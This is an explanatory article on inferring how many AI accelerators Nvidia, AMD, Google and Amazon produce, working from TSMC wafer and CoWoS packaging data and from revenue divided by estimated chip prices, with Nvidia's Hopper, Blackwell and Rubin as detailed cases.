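# Inferring AI accelerator production from wafers, costs and revenue

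## How AI accelerators are made and how their number can be inferred

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller, and AMD is its main American rival. Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium chips, both primarily for their own data centers. These companies rarely publish how many accelerators they make, so analysts infer the number either from the wafers and factory capacity used to make them or from the money customers pay for them.

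Accelerators are naturally counted in packages. A package is the finished module that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, beside their memory. Counting dies instead doubles the number for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has two large dies in each package. A package count does not account for differences in speed, so a separate step converts it into H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

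### From wafer to server

Production starts at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer that makes the logic dies for all four designers. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across, using the process generations ("nodes") it labels 3 nm and 5 nm. Testing the dies on the wafer and sawing them apart takes another one to four weeks. This step removes the faulty dies and leaves dozens of usable ones per wafer.

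The next step is packaging. An accelerator has to move data between logic and memory very quickly, and a conventional package has no room for enough wires between the two. TSMC's CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) process solves this by placing the logic dies on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC bonds the dies to a whole wafer of interposers, thins that wafer until the vertical connections through it are exposed, adds solder bumps underneath and cuts the wafer into separate modules. Each module then goes onto a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. A failure at this stage is expensive because the good dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package.

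Final testing can also slow output. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and the coming Rubin generation will probably take longer still. After testing, server makers mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and the vendor records the sale.

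Because these steps take weeks, wafer and sales figures for the same quarter describe partly different chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has built the most detailed public model of these inputs. Its *Methodology* assumes that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. On that assumption, two-thirds of the packaging for chips sold in the second quarter happened in the first.

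### What each step leaves on the public record

| Stage | Public trace | What the analyst has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's quarterly revenue by node | Price per wafer; the part that goes to accelerators |
| CoWoS packaging | Capacity and bookings reported by analysts and the trade press | Actual use; packages per wafer; yield |
| Memory | HBM revenue and market-size statements from memory makers | Gigabytes per package; price per gigabyte |
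| Unsold stock | Inventory on balance sheets, recorded at cost | The part that is accelerators; cost of each |
| Sale | Vendor revenue by business segment | The part that is accelerators; average price |
| Any stage | An occasional unit count from a company | Whether it means dies or packages, ordered, shipped or installed |

Logic wafers leave the most official trace, because TSMC publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33 percent and 5 nm 28 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Converting revenue to wafers requires a price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI divides $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue by an assumed $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 385,000, and in the other three quarters of 2025 Epoch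 AI's estimates were 6 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suspects that its fixed price explains the difference, since the real average price changes with the mix of customers and process variants. TSMC also publishes a count of wafers shipped, which was 4.476 million in the third quarter of 2026 according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), but this count combines all nodes, and the newest ones make up a small part of it.

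There is no official figure for packaging. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate of more than 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month for 2026, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of more than 130,000. The second figure is nearly a quarter higher, so accelerator counts inferred from the two would differ by that much even if every other assumption were the same.

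Memory makers disclose more, but piecemeal. Micron has put the whole HBM market at about $35 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the market for single quarters by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. SK Hynix, for example, has stated that HBM made up 40 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory chips that includes HBM, in late 2024. The market shares come from a research firm, and any error in them leads to an error in the estimated total.

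### Counting forward from wafers

A supply-based estimate starts with packaging:

*packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield*

Yield is the share of items that work after a manufacturing step. A CoWoS wafer means a 300 mm wafer's worth of packaging and has no fixed relation to a wafer of logic dies, which needs its own formula:

*logic wafers = packages ÷ (packages per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

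Here "packages per logic wafer" is the number of dies that fit on the wafer divided by the number of logic dies in each package. Packaging yield appears again because failed packages destroy good dies.

Die size enters this formula twice. A 300 mm wafer has about 67,900 mm² of usable surface after losing 3 mm around the edge. That is nearly 85 times the area of an 800 mm² die, but a standard approximation gives only about 61 whole dies because rectangles don't fill a circle. A large die is also more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest textbook model, die yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is die area and D is defect density. At one defect per 20 cm², 67 percent of 8 cm² dies work, compared with 82 percent of 4 cm² dies. Epoch AI uses yields of 50 to 85 percent for advanced nodes. The true values are trade secrets, and designers make them even harder to estimate by selling dies with a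 faulty block switched off.

Putting two dies in each package halves the number of packages per logic wafer, from about 61 to 30. TSMC tests the dies before packaging and can pair good ones together, so a defective die does not waste a good one.

The area of the interposer likewise limits how many packages can be made from a CoWoS wafer. TSMC's *CoWoS®* gives a maximum of about 2,700 mm² for the standard version, CoWoS-S. This is 3.3 times the reticle, the largest field that a lithography machine can expose in one shot. By area alone, a wafer holds at most 25 interposers of that size. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that in October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packages of five times reticle size as already in production and said that nine and fourteen times were planned. At five times reticle size, a wafer holds at most 16 interposers,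 so the number of CoWoS wafers can rise much faster than the number of accelerators. Packaging yield matters less in a mature process. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, the newer version for larger packages that Blackwell uses.

The weak point is usually the wafer count itself. Capacity is what a line could process in a period. An allocation is the part of that capacity that a customer has reportedly booked. Neither is output, and the difference can be large for several reasons:

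- Analysts tend to report capacity as a year-end rate. If a line grows steadily from 40,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, it can process about 660,000 in the year. Twelve times the December rate is 840,000, too high by 27 percent.
- Customers ask for more than they will all need. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's stated demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth."
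- TSMC moves capacity between customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports such an adjustment in the third quarter of 2026, with more 3 nm capacity going to Amazon's chip subsidiary.
- Some CoWoS wafers carry no accelerators. Morgan Stanley forecasts that AMD's share of CoWoS will rise in 2027 on demand for processors, according to Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. An analyst who multiplied AMD's whole allocation by packages per wafer would be counting server processors as accelerators.

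### Counting backward from revenue

A revenue-based estimate needs only a division:

*units = accelerator revenue ÷ average price*

Both terms take work. Companies report revenue for a business segment, which can include networking gear or ordinary processors, and the analyst has to strip those out and split the rest among chip models. For the price, the best case is a reported one. Where there is none, the analyst adds up the bill of materials, meaning the cost of the logic, memory, packaging and other parts of one accelerator, and scales it by the seller's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after production cost:

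*price = bill of materials ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* puts memory at 63 percent of the four designers' combined component spending in the last quarter of 2025, packaging at 15 percent and logic at 13 percent. An error in the assumed price of HBM therefore distorts an estimate based on component costs more than the same percentage error in the price of logic wafers.

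Revenue also leaves out chips that a company has made but not sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, apparently meant for China. Earlier that year, after new US export restrictions, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory of the H20, a model for the Chinese market. Since accountants record inventory at cost, Epoch AI divides the write-off by an H20's bill of materials and gets 600,000 to 700,000 units. All these chips used wafers, packaging and memory, but none appear as sales in 2025 revenue.

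### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses 10,000 CoWoS wafers in a year, each with room for 20 packages, and 90 percent of packages work:

10,000 × 20 × 0.9 = 180,000 accelerators

Each package has two logic dies, a logic wafer holds 60 dies, and 80 percent of dies work. A logic wafer then holds the dies for 30 packages, and the company needs 180,000 ÷ (30 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8,333 logic wafers.

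Unit sales can be estimated by dividing accelerator revenue by a price inferred from the cost of parts and the gross margin. A logic wafer costs $18,000 and yields 48 good dies, so the two dies in each accelerator cost $750, or $833 including dies lost in failed packages. A CoWoS wafer costs $15,000 and yields 18 good packages, or $833 per good package. Memory costs $2,700, or $3,000 after the same packaging loss, and other parts cost $333, bringing the total to $5,000. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the price is $5,000 ÷ 0.25 = $20,000. If the company reports $3.6 billion of accelerator revenue, it sold 180,000 units.

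The two routes agree here because the inputs were chosen to make them agree. Now raise one input at a time by a tenth, leaving the others alone:

| Input raised by 10% | New value | Inferred accelerators | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 11,000 | 198,000 | +10% |
| Packaging yield (supply side) | 99% | 198,000 | +10% |
| Die yield (supply side) | 88% | 180,000 | none |
| Accelerator revenue | $3.96 billion | 198,000 | +10% |
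| Bill of materials | $5,500 | 163,636 | −9% |
| Gross margin | 82.5% | 126,000 | −30% |

A higher die yield does not change the count, because packaging sets the limit; it only lowers the number of logic wafers needed, to about 7,576. Gross margin is the riskiest input because the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, so when the margin is high, a small error in it causes a large error in the price. Assuming a margin of 77.5 percent instead of 75 percent lowers the count by a tenth. Companies publish margins for the whole firm and seldom for one chip, so even a rough reported price is useful.

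With real data, the two estimates seldom agree this closely. If the supply-based estimate is well above the revenue-based one, some chips may be unsold, some capacity may be unused, or the analyst may have assumed too high a price.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

Every accelerator of this type needs logic, packaging and memory, so output cannot exceed what the scarcest of them allows. Suppose the company above also had 40,000 logic wafers and enough memory for 250,000 packages before losses. The logic would be enough for 864,000 finished accelerators and the memory for 225,000, but the CoWoS wafers would still limit output to 180,000. An analyst who knew only the logic figure would have a correct upper limit, but at 4.8 times the CoWoS limit it would be too high to be of much use.

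In 2025, packaging and memory appear to have limited accelerator production more than logic wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. If those shares are accurate and the mix of chips is held fixed, the four could have made at most 15 percent more accelerators by taking all the packaging capacity, or 11 percent more by taking all the memory. The supply of logic wafers alone would have allowed ten times as many accelerators. Most of the other logic wafers went into phones, computers and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because an accelerator designer could outbid these other buyers for wafers without waiting for a new factory.

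The shares also serve as a test of the revenue method. Epoch AI counts chips without using wafer data. It starts mostly from sales estimates, adjusts for inventory and then calculates the components those chips must have used. If the chips required more CoWoS wafers than TSMC could process, either the count or the capacity figure would be wrong. The counts pass this test for 2025 as a whole, with about a 5 percent chance that they exceed the HBM supply and almost none that they exceed CoWoS capacity. In the first quarter of 2025 the margin is much smaller, and many of the model's runs exceed CoWoS capacity.

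According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the 13 percent of CoWoS left unaccounted for is a mix of idle capacity, purchases by designers outside the dataset, stock held by suppliers and model error.

The scarcest input also changes over time. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers took 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, then 83 to 86 percent for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Meanwhile, memory became tighter, and by the fourth quarter they were taking 97 percent of HBM. In July 2026, Wei said on TSMC's call that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and two months later Chen reported shortages at 3 nm and 2 nm as well as in CoWoS. An estimate for 2026 that assumes logic supply is as ample as it was in 2025 could miss the input that limits production.

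### What a 90 percent interval covers

Almost every input above is a range, and analysts often combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. In the version that Epoch AI describes, each uncertain input gets a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The computer draws a random value for each input and calculates the result, repeating this 10,000 times for Epoch AI's current dataset. The middle result is the median, and the range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results is the 90 percent interval. In the invented example, let CoWoS wafers range from 9,000 to 11,000, packages per wafer from 18 to 22 and packaging yield from 85 to 95 percent. The lowest and highest possible results are about 138,000 and 230,000 accelerators, but the 90 percent interval is only about 162,000 to 199,000 because the three inputs are rarely all near their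 lowest or all near their highest values.

That narrowing depends on drawing each input independently. If all three ranges relied on the same mistaken source, their errors would move together and the interval would widen to about 150,000 to 213,000. More draws estimate the interval more precisely, but they don't correct for errors the model leaves out. If a fifth of the company's CoWoS wafers carried server processors, for example, the true count would be 144,000, well below the interval.

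Epoch AI's revisions show that a model's structure can substantially affect its estimates. An earlier version attributes over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 12 percent of advanced logic to the four designers, compared with 87 and 10 percent in the later version. Among other differences, the earlier version assumes that logic fabrication takes place 16 weeks before shipment, rather than ten. Both versions leave out stocks of parts for Google's and Amazon's chips, so they probably underestimate those companies' consumption, and the simulation does not correct for this.

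Comparison with outside estimates is a better check, provided they are independent. Epoch AI puts AMD's share of CoWoS in 2025 at 8.6 percent and notes that SemiWiki, an industry site, puts it at 8 percent. But Epoch AI calculates the share by dividing by total capacity, and SemiWiki is one of its sources for that total, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

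## Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell sales: dividing revenue by price

Nvidia offers the best test of the revenue method. It reports data center sales every quarter, and its executives say roughly how much each chip generation brought in. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave unit totals for two generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper, the older generation, includes the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. Blackwell includes the B200 and the later B300. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), but it has sometimes used the term for a whole package and sometimes for a single die.

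### From revenue to a number of packages

Epoch AI's model starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which is its data center revenue minus networking (the switches and cables that connect accelerators). Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 roughly covers calendar year 2025.

| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 to Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
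| Feb 2023 to Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Feb 2024 to Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb 2025 to Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The compute figure for the first period is an estimate, because no explicit networking figure was available. The four periods total $263.5 billion. Some of that money paid for software and rented computing (about $2 billion in 2024, when compute revenue was roughly $100 billion), so the model treats 95 to 99 percent of the total as hardware sales.

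Nvidia does not regularly publish its revenue by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of compute revenue in the next quarter. By the quarter to October 2025, the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI's model separately counts the reduced versions that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20, which made up around 15 percent of sales while their export was legal. The model groups the H200 with the H100, since Nvidia never separated them, and sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center chip, to zero.

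The last input is the price of each chip. These are the main ranges in the model, with the geometric mean (the square root of the lowest price times the highest) as the midpoint:

| Chip and year | Price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 to 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 | $28,200 |
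| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000 to $13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200, in GB200 systems | $33,000 to $42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300, in GB300 systems | $38,000 to $49,000 | $43,200 |

The quarter to October 2025 makes a convenient example. Compute revenue was $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If 97 percent of it was hardware, that leaves $41.7 billion. A summary of the earnings call by VectorShift puts Hopper revenue at about $2 billion and H20 revenue at about $50 million, so Blackwell brought in about $39.7 billion. Two-thirds of that is $26.5 billion for the B300 and one-third is $13.2 billion for the B200:

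$26.5 billion ÷ $43,200 ≈ 610,000 B300s

$13.2 billion ÷ $37,200 ≈ 360,000 B200s

The total is about 970,000 Blackwell packages in three months, with a range from about 860,000 if both prices are at the top of their ranges to about 1.1 million if both are at the bottom. Nvidia publishes its revenue, so most of the uncertainty comes from the prices.

### What the price of a chip includes

Nvidia earns more compute revenue per accelerator than a bare accelerator costs, because it also sells servers. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis put the eight H100s in a server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per H100, roughly 38 percent more. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in a server at this price and booked the whole price as compute revenue, dividing that revenue by $24,000 would have overstated the number of H100s sold by the same 38 percent.

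Most H100s went to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around them. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20 percent of its data center revenue. Parts other than GPUs make up about 28 percent of such a server's price, so they would account for 5 or 6 percent of revenue, and some of them count as networking anyway. Nvidia's cloud service has a smaller effect. It runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back, so it adds revenue without adding chips.

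Blackwell is harder to price because customers mostly buy it in racks. The most common one, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell packages, 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per package. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per package. Networking was 18 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in one recent quarter. Because that figure also covers equipment outside the racks, Epoch AI treats it as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack. Subtracting 18 percent from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per package. Epoch AI chooses a range of $35,000 to $40,000, then widens it to $33,000 to $42,000. The price includes the Grace processors because Nvidia counts them as compute revenue too.

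Three clues to the B300's price agree fairly well. HSBC prices a GB300 rack about 15 percent above a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, 10 to 20 percent more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of what smaller cloud companies paid for a GB200 rack. The B300 also has about 100 GB more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte and a 75 percent gross margin, that would add about $6,000 to the price of each package.

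Prices estimated from production cost are much lower. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,600 at Nvidia's company-wide margin of about 75 percent. Epoch AI's component model puts the cost of an H200's parts at $3,480, which implies a price of $13,920 at the same margin, little more than half of what Hopper chips sold for in 2025. Using that lower price would give 84 percent more H200s for the same revenue. Either flagship chips earn a much higher margin than the company as a whole, or the cost estimates leave out a lot of what the customer pays for.

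### Huang's totals against the model

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" outside China. The Blackwell number counts dies, two to a package, so it means 3 million packages. Epoch AI compared these totals with its own estimates for the same period:

| Generation | Model | Huang's total, in packages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
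| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The total is very close partly because the two errors cancel. Blackwell is the faster chip, so an estimate with too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells understates computing power by more than 2 percent.

The Hopper result is not an independent test, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis had put the H100 at $20,000 to $23,000, below the bottom of the model's price range for that year.

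The adjustment mattered because multiplying compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share gives about $126 billion, 26 percent more than Huang's figure. At $25,000 each, that revenue would imply 5 million Hoppers. The model's estimate is 4.3 million because its average price, a little over $29,000, is also higher than Huang's.

Epoch AI suggests several places where the extra $26 billion could have come from:

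- Huang may have rounded. Both of his numbers look round, but $126 billion is a long way from $100 billion.
- Some of the revenue paid for server parts. If these were 5 or 6 percent of the total, they would explain about $7 billion.
- Some of it came from the L40, which the model counts as Hopper. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that they came close to $20 billion.
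- Software and other extras may have been more than the 1 to 4 percent that the model allows. Each additional percentage point would be worth a little over $1 billion.
- The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to the A100 or Blackwell.

Server parts and the L40 together might account for $10 billion. The rest has to come from rounding, the split between generations, or something not on the list.

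Rounding does not explain the gap for Blackwell, because the model's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million, not 6 million. Epoch AI also points out that the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

Reassigning revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would correct both errors, but Hopper may not have had enough revenue. The model's mix of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s comes to about $100 billion at the midpoint prices, or $39,400 per package. At that price, the missing 460,000 packages would require another $18 billion. Hopper made up 15 to 20 percent of the $68 billion of compute revenue from February to July 2025 and brought in about $2 billion the next quarter, for a total of only $12 billion to $16 billion. Even if all of that were reassigned, the model would still have too few Blackwell packages. Little revenue from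 before February 2025 could be reassigned, because Blackwell had barely started shipping and Nvidia reported Blackwell revenue for the one quarter that mattered.

The price is therefore the more likely source of the discrepancy. Dividing $100 billion by 3 million packages gives $33,400 each, 15 percent below the model's average. Pricing both chips at the bottom of their ranges raises the count to 2.87 million, and moving a few billion dollars of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would make up the rest. Sales of Blackwells outside the GB200 and GB300 systems would also raise the count, because Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of such a system and the separately sold B200, B300 and B100 cost less.

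A remark about racks also suggests that the model's price is too high. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At that pace they would install about 13,000 racks in a quarter, holding about 936,000 packages. At the model's price of $39,400 each, those packages would cost $36.9 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue in the next quarter was about $41 billion, of which compute would be about $34.5 billion at its usual share of 84 percent. At $33,400 each, the packages would cost $31.3 billion, which fits within that compute revenue. Nvidia described the pace at only one moment, and installation can lag behind sales, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

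### When a GPU is half a package

According to the small print on Huang's October 2025 slide, Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, "are 2 GPUs per chip". Hopper has one large die, so the slide counted Hopper in packages and Blackwell in dies. Press reports repeated the figures of 6 million for Blackwell and 20 million for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026. Read literally, the 6 million means that Blackwell had already outsold Hopper by half, but in packages it had sold a quarter less. The 20 million is five times Hopper's total, but it represents only two and a half times as many packages.

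Revenue alone is enough to show that the six million figure can't be a count of Blackwell packages. At $37,200 each, six million packages would have brought in $223 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2022 to October 2025 was $263.5 billion, which would leave only about $40 billion for everything else, but Hopper alone had brought in at least $100 billion.

Product names add to the confusion, because similar labels refer to different amounts of hardware:

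| Product | Packages | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1 | 2 |
| GB200 superchip (with one Grace processor) | 2 | 4 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 144 |

Nvidia has changed more than once whether its product names count packages or dies. "NVL72" counts packages. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in August 2025, the company called the coming Rubin system "NVLink 144", which is consistent with counting dies, since the rack has 72 packages and 144 dies. By November 2026, Nvidia was calling it Vera Rubin NVL72 (Vera is the processor that accompanies Rubin).

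In March 2025 Huang gave a figure of 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for the four largest American cloud companies. This must describe orders or planned deliveries rather than shipments. Blackwell revenue of $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 corresponds to only about 300,000 packages, and Nvidia did not reach 3 million packages shipped to all its customers outside China until October 2025.

The 3.6 million figure is also more likely to count dies. At $37,200 each, 3.6 million packages would cost $134 billion. NVIDIA's revenue slides show $123.8 billion of sales to hyperscale customers in fiscal 2026, including networking, older chips and sales to companies other than those four. If the figure counts dies, it means 1.8 million packages worth about $67 billion, which leaves room in the total for those other sales. This isn't conclusive, because customers can place orders for delivery in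 a later year. But an analyst who entered 3.6 million packages as 2025 shipments would probably have doubled the number of packages and counted some of them too early.

Newer announcements also leave unclear whether "GPU" means a package or a die. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said that Amazon's cloud division would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and that Google's new service could support up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs. The return to the NVL72 name suggests that she meant packages, but a careful count would include both readings until Nvidia clarifies. Both figures are also plans or upper limits, so they belong with forecasts rather than sales.

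### Chips that never reach revenue

Estimating Nvidia's 2025 production from its sales requires adding the H20s and H200s it made but did not sell. Epoch AI's estimate of 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, based on the $1.9 billion write-down, implies a production cost of $2,700 to $3,200 each. Outside reports of the number of H20s affected by the April 2025 restrictions also gave 600,000 to 700,000. H20 sales had been about 350,000 a quarter, so the unsold stock was nearly two quarters' worth.

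NVIDIA (2026) lists larger H20 charges of $4.5 billion for the quarter to April 2025, and a release of $180 million in the following quarter. Nvidia attributed the charge to inventory and purchase obligations, which are commitments to suppliers, some of them for parts that never became chips. The $1.9 billion is presumably the inventory portion. At the same unit cost, the full $4.5 billion would give about 1.5 million H20s, more than twice the estimate based on $1.9 billion. The $1.9 billion is the better basis for estimating finished chips, though it too may be somewhat high, because inventory can include unfinished dies and unused memory. The $180 million release corresponds to about 60,000 chips if Nvidia valued them at that unit cost.

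A write-down also removes the chips from later balance sheets, so Nvidia's reported inventory at the end of 2025 would include little value for the H20s, even if they were still in a warehouse.

The 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported remained in inventory. At $3,480 each, they would have cost about $2.4 billion to make. Had Nvidia sold them at the 2025 midpoint price of $25,600, they would have added almost $18 billion to revenue. The 700,000 figure can be checked only loosely against Nvidia's accounts, which do not divide inventory by product. Nvidia's published balance sheet lists total inventory of $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026, and Epoch AI gives $8.8 billion of that as finished goods. The H200s would then be 28 percent of finished goods, which is possible, but 300,000 or a million H200s would also be possible.

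Later statements are consistent with the stock remaining unsold. On the May 2026 call, NVIDIA said that the US government had approved licenses to ship H200s to Chinese customers, but that these had produced no revenue and it did not know whether China would allow the imports. These statements do not rule out sales to buyers outside China.

The H20s and H200s total about 1.35 million packages, equal to about a fifth of the 6.84 million sold outside China through October 2025 in the model's count. Any comparison of sales with Nvidia's CoWoS bookings has to include them. They matter less in a comparison of computing power, because the H20 is a heavily cut-down chip.

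Ordinary stock is a smaller problem because Nvidia usually sells it. Excluding the H200s, about $6.4 billion of finished goods remained in January 2026. That would be about 1 million packages if all were B200s at $6,400 each, and fewer if most were the costlier B300. One million packages is about one quarter's sales, which is consistent with Epoch AI's assumption that Nvidia sells finished Blackwells within roughly three months. By July 2026 total inventory had grown to $31.6 billion. When stock grows this fast, a quarter's sales understate its production.

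### The quarter to 25 October 2026

Nvidia's data center revenue has doubled since the last quarter the model covers. The company reported $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The Rubin generation brought in nearly $20 billion of this in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

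To repeat the calculation, an analyst first has to separate compute revenue from networking revenue, and Nvidia has made that harder. Until early 2026 it gave the split in writing. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists $51.3 billion of compute and $11.0 billion of networking for the quarter to January 2026. In May 2026 Nvidia announced a new framework that divides data center revenue by type of customer, into Hyperscale and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) (NVIDIA, 2026). On the call that day, Kress still gave the old split aloud, with $60 billion of compute and $15 billion of networking. Nvidia's August release gives only the data center total, and the accompanying revenue slides divide it by customer.

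Revenue by customer group doesn't separate accelerator sales from networking sales, because both groups buy both products. For the October 2026 quarter, Tom's Hardware gives $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from the other group. The quarter's accounts also report $106 billion for a "Compute & Networking" segment, which combines accelerators and networking.

When Nvidia leaves out the compute revenue figure it used to publish, the method still works, but the analyst has to estimate that figure by assuming a networking share. Networking's share rose from 16 percent in the quarter to October 2025 to 18 percent in the next quarter and 20 percent in the quarter to April 2026. Applied to $107.6 billion, a share of 16 percent leaves $90.4 billion of compute revenue, while 25 percent leaves $80.7 billion. At the B300's midpoint price, the difference equals about 225,000 packages.

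With networking at 20 percent, compute revenue would be $86.1 billion. Subtracting $16 billion for Rubin leaves about $70 billion. If all of that came from B300s, the count would be about 1.6 million, or 1.4 million to 1.8 million across the price range. That could be too high because some of the revenue may have come from other products. On the May call, Nvidia expected nearly $20 billion of processor revenue for the fiscal year, some of it from Vera processors sold on their own. If $5 billion of such sales fell in this quarter, the count would drop by about 115,000. Nvidia has also begun full production of the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for running models, and this calculation would count its sales as B300s. The estimate could also be too low. If the assumed price is too high by as much as it seems to have been in 2025, the true count would be 18 percent higher.

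Nvidia has not given a unit count for Rubin, and Rubin's price is less well documented than Blackwell's. The nearest guide is the B300, at $38,000 to $49,000. At the midpoints of their price ranges, the B200 cost 45 percent more than a 2025 Hopper. A similar increase over the B300 would put Rubin at a little over $60,000. The $20 billion is revenue for the whole platform, which includes networking chips and may include Vera processors sold separately. The table shows how many Rubin packages the $20 billion would pay for after removing those items. The price per package already includes its share of the processors in the rack, so subtracting those from the revenue would count them twice.

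| Share for networking and separate processors | $40,000 per package | $50,000 per package | $60,000 per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450,000 | 360,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 320,000 | 267,000 |
| 30% | 350,000 | 280,000 | 233,000 |

The highest count is nearly twice the lowest. Price affects the count more than the share for other products does. Raising the price from $40,000 to $60,000 cuts the count by a third, while raising the share from 10 to 30 percent cuts it by 22 percent. Huang's 2025 convention would double every count in the table, so a report of 640,000 Rubin "GPUs" could describe the same shipments as the 320,000 packages in the middle of the table.

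Estimating price from production cost would be especially unreliable for this generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to keep its agreed prices, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. At the midpoint of that range, 71.5 percent, the ratio of price to cost would fall from almost 4 to about 3.5. An analyst who applied the old margin to the new costs would overstate the price by 13 percent and count too few chips. Nvidia plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, so a Rubin price inferred from the first shipments may not hold for later ones.

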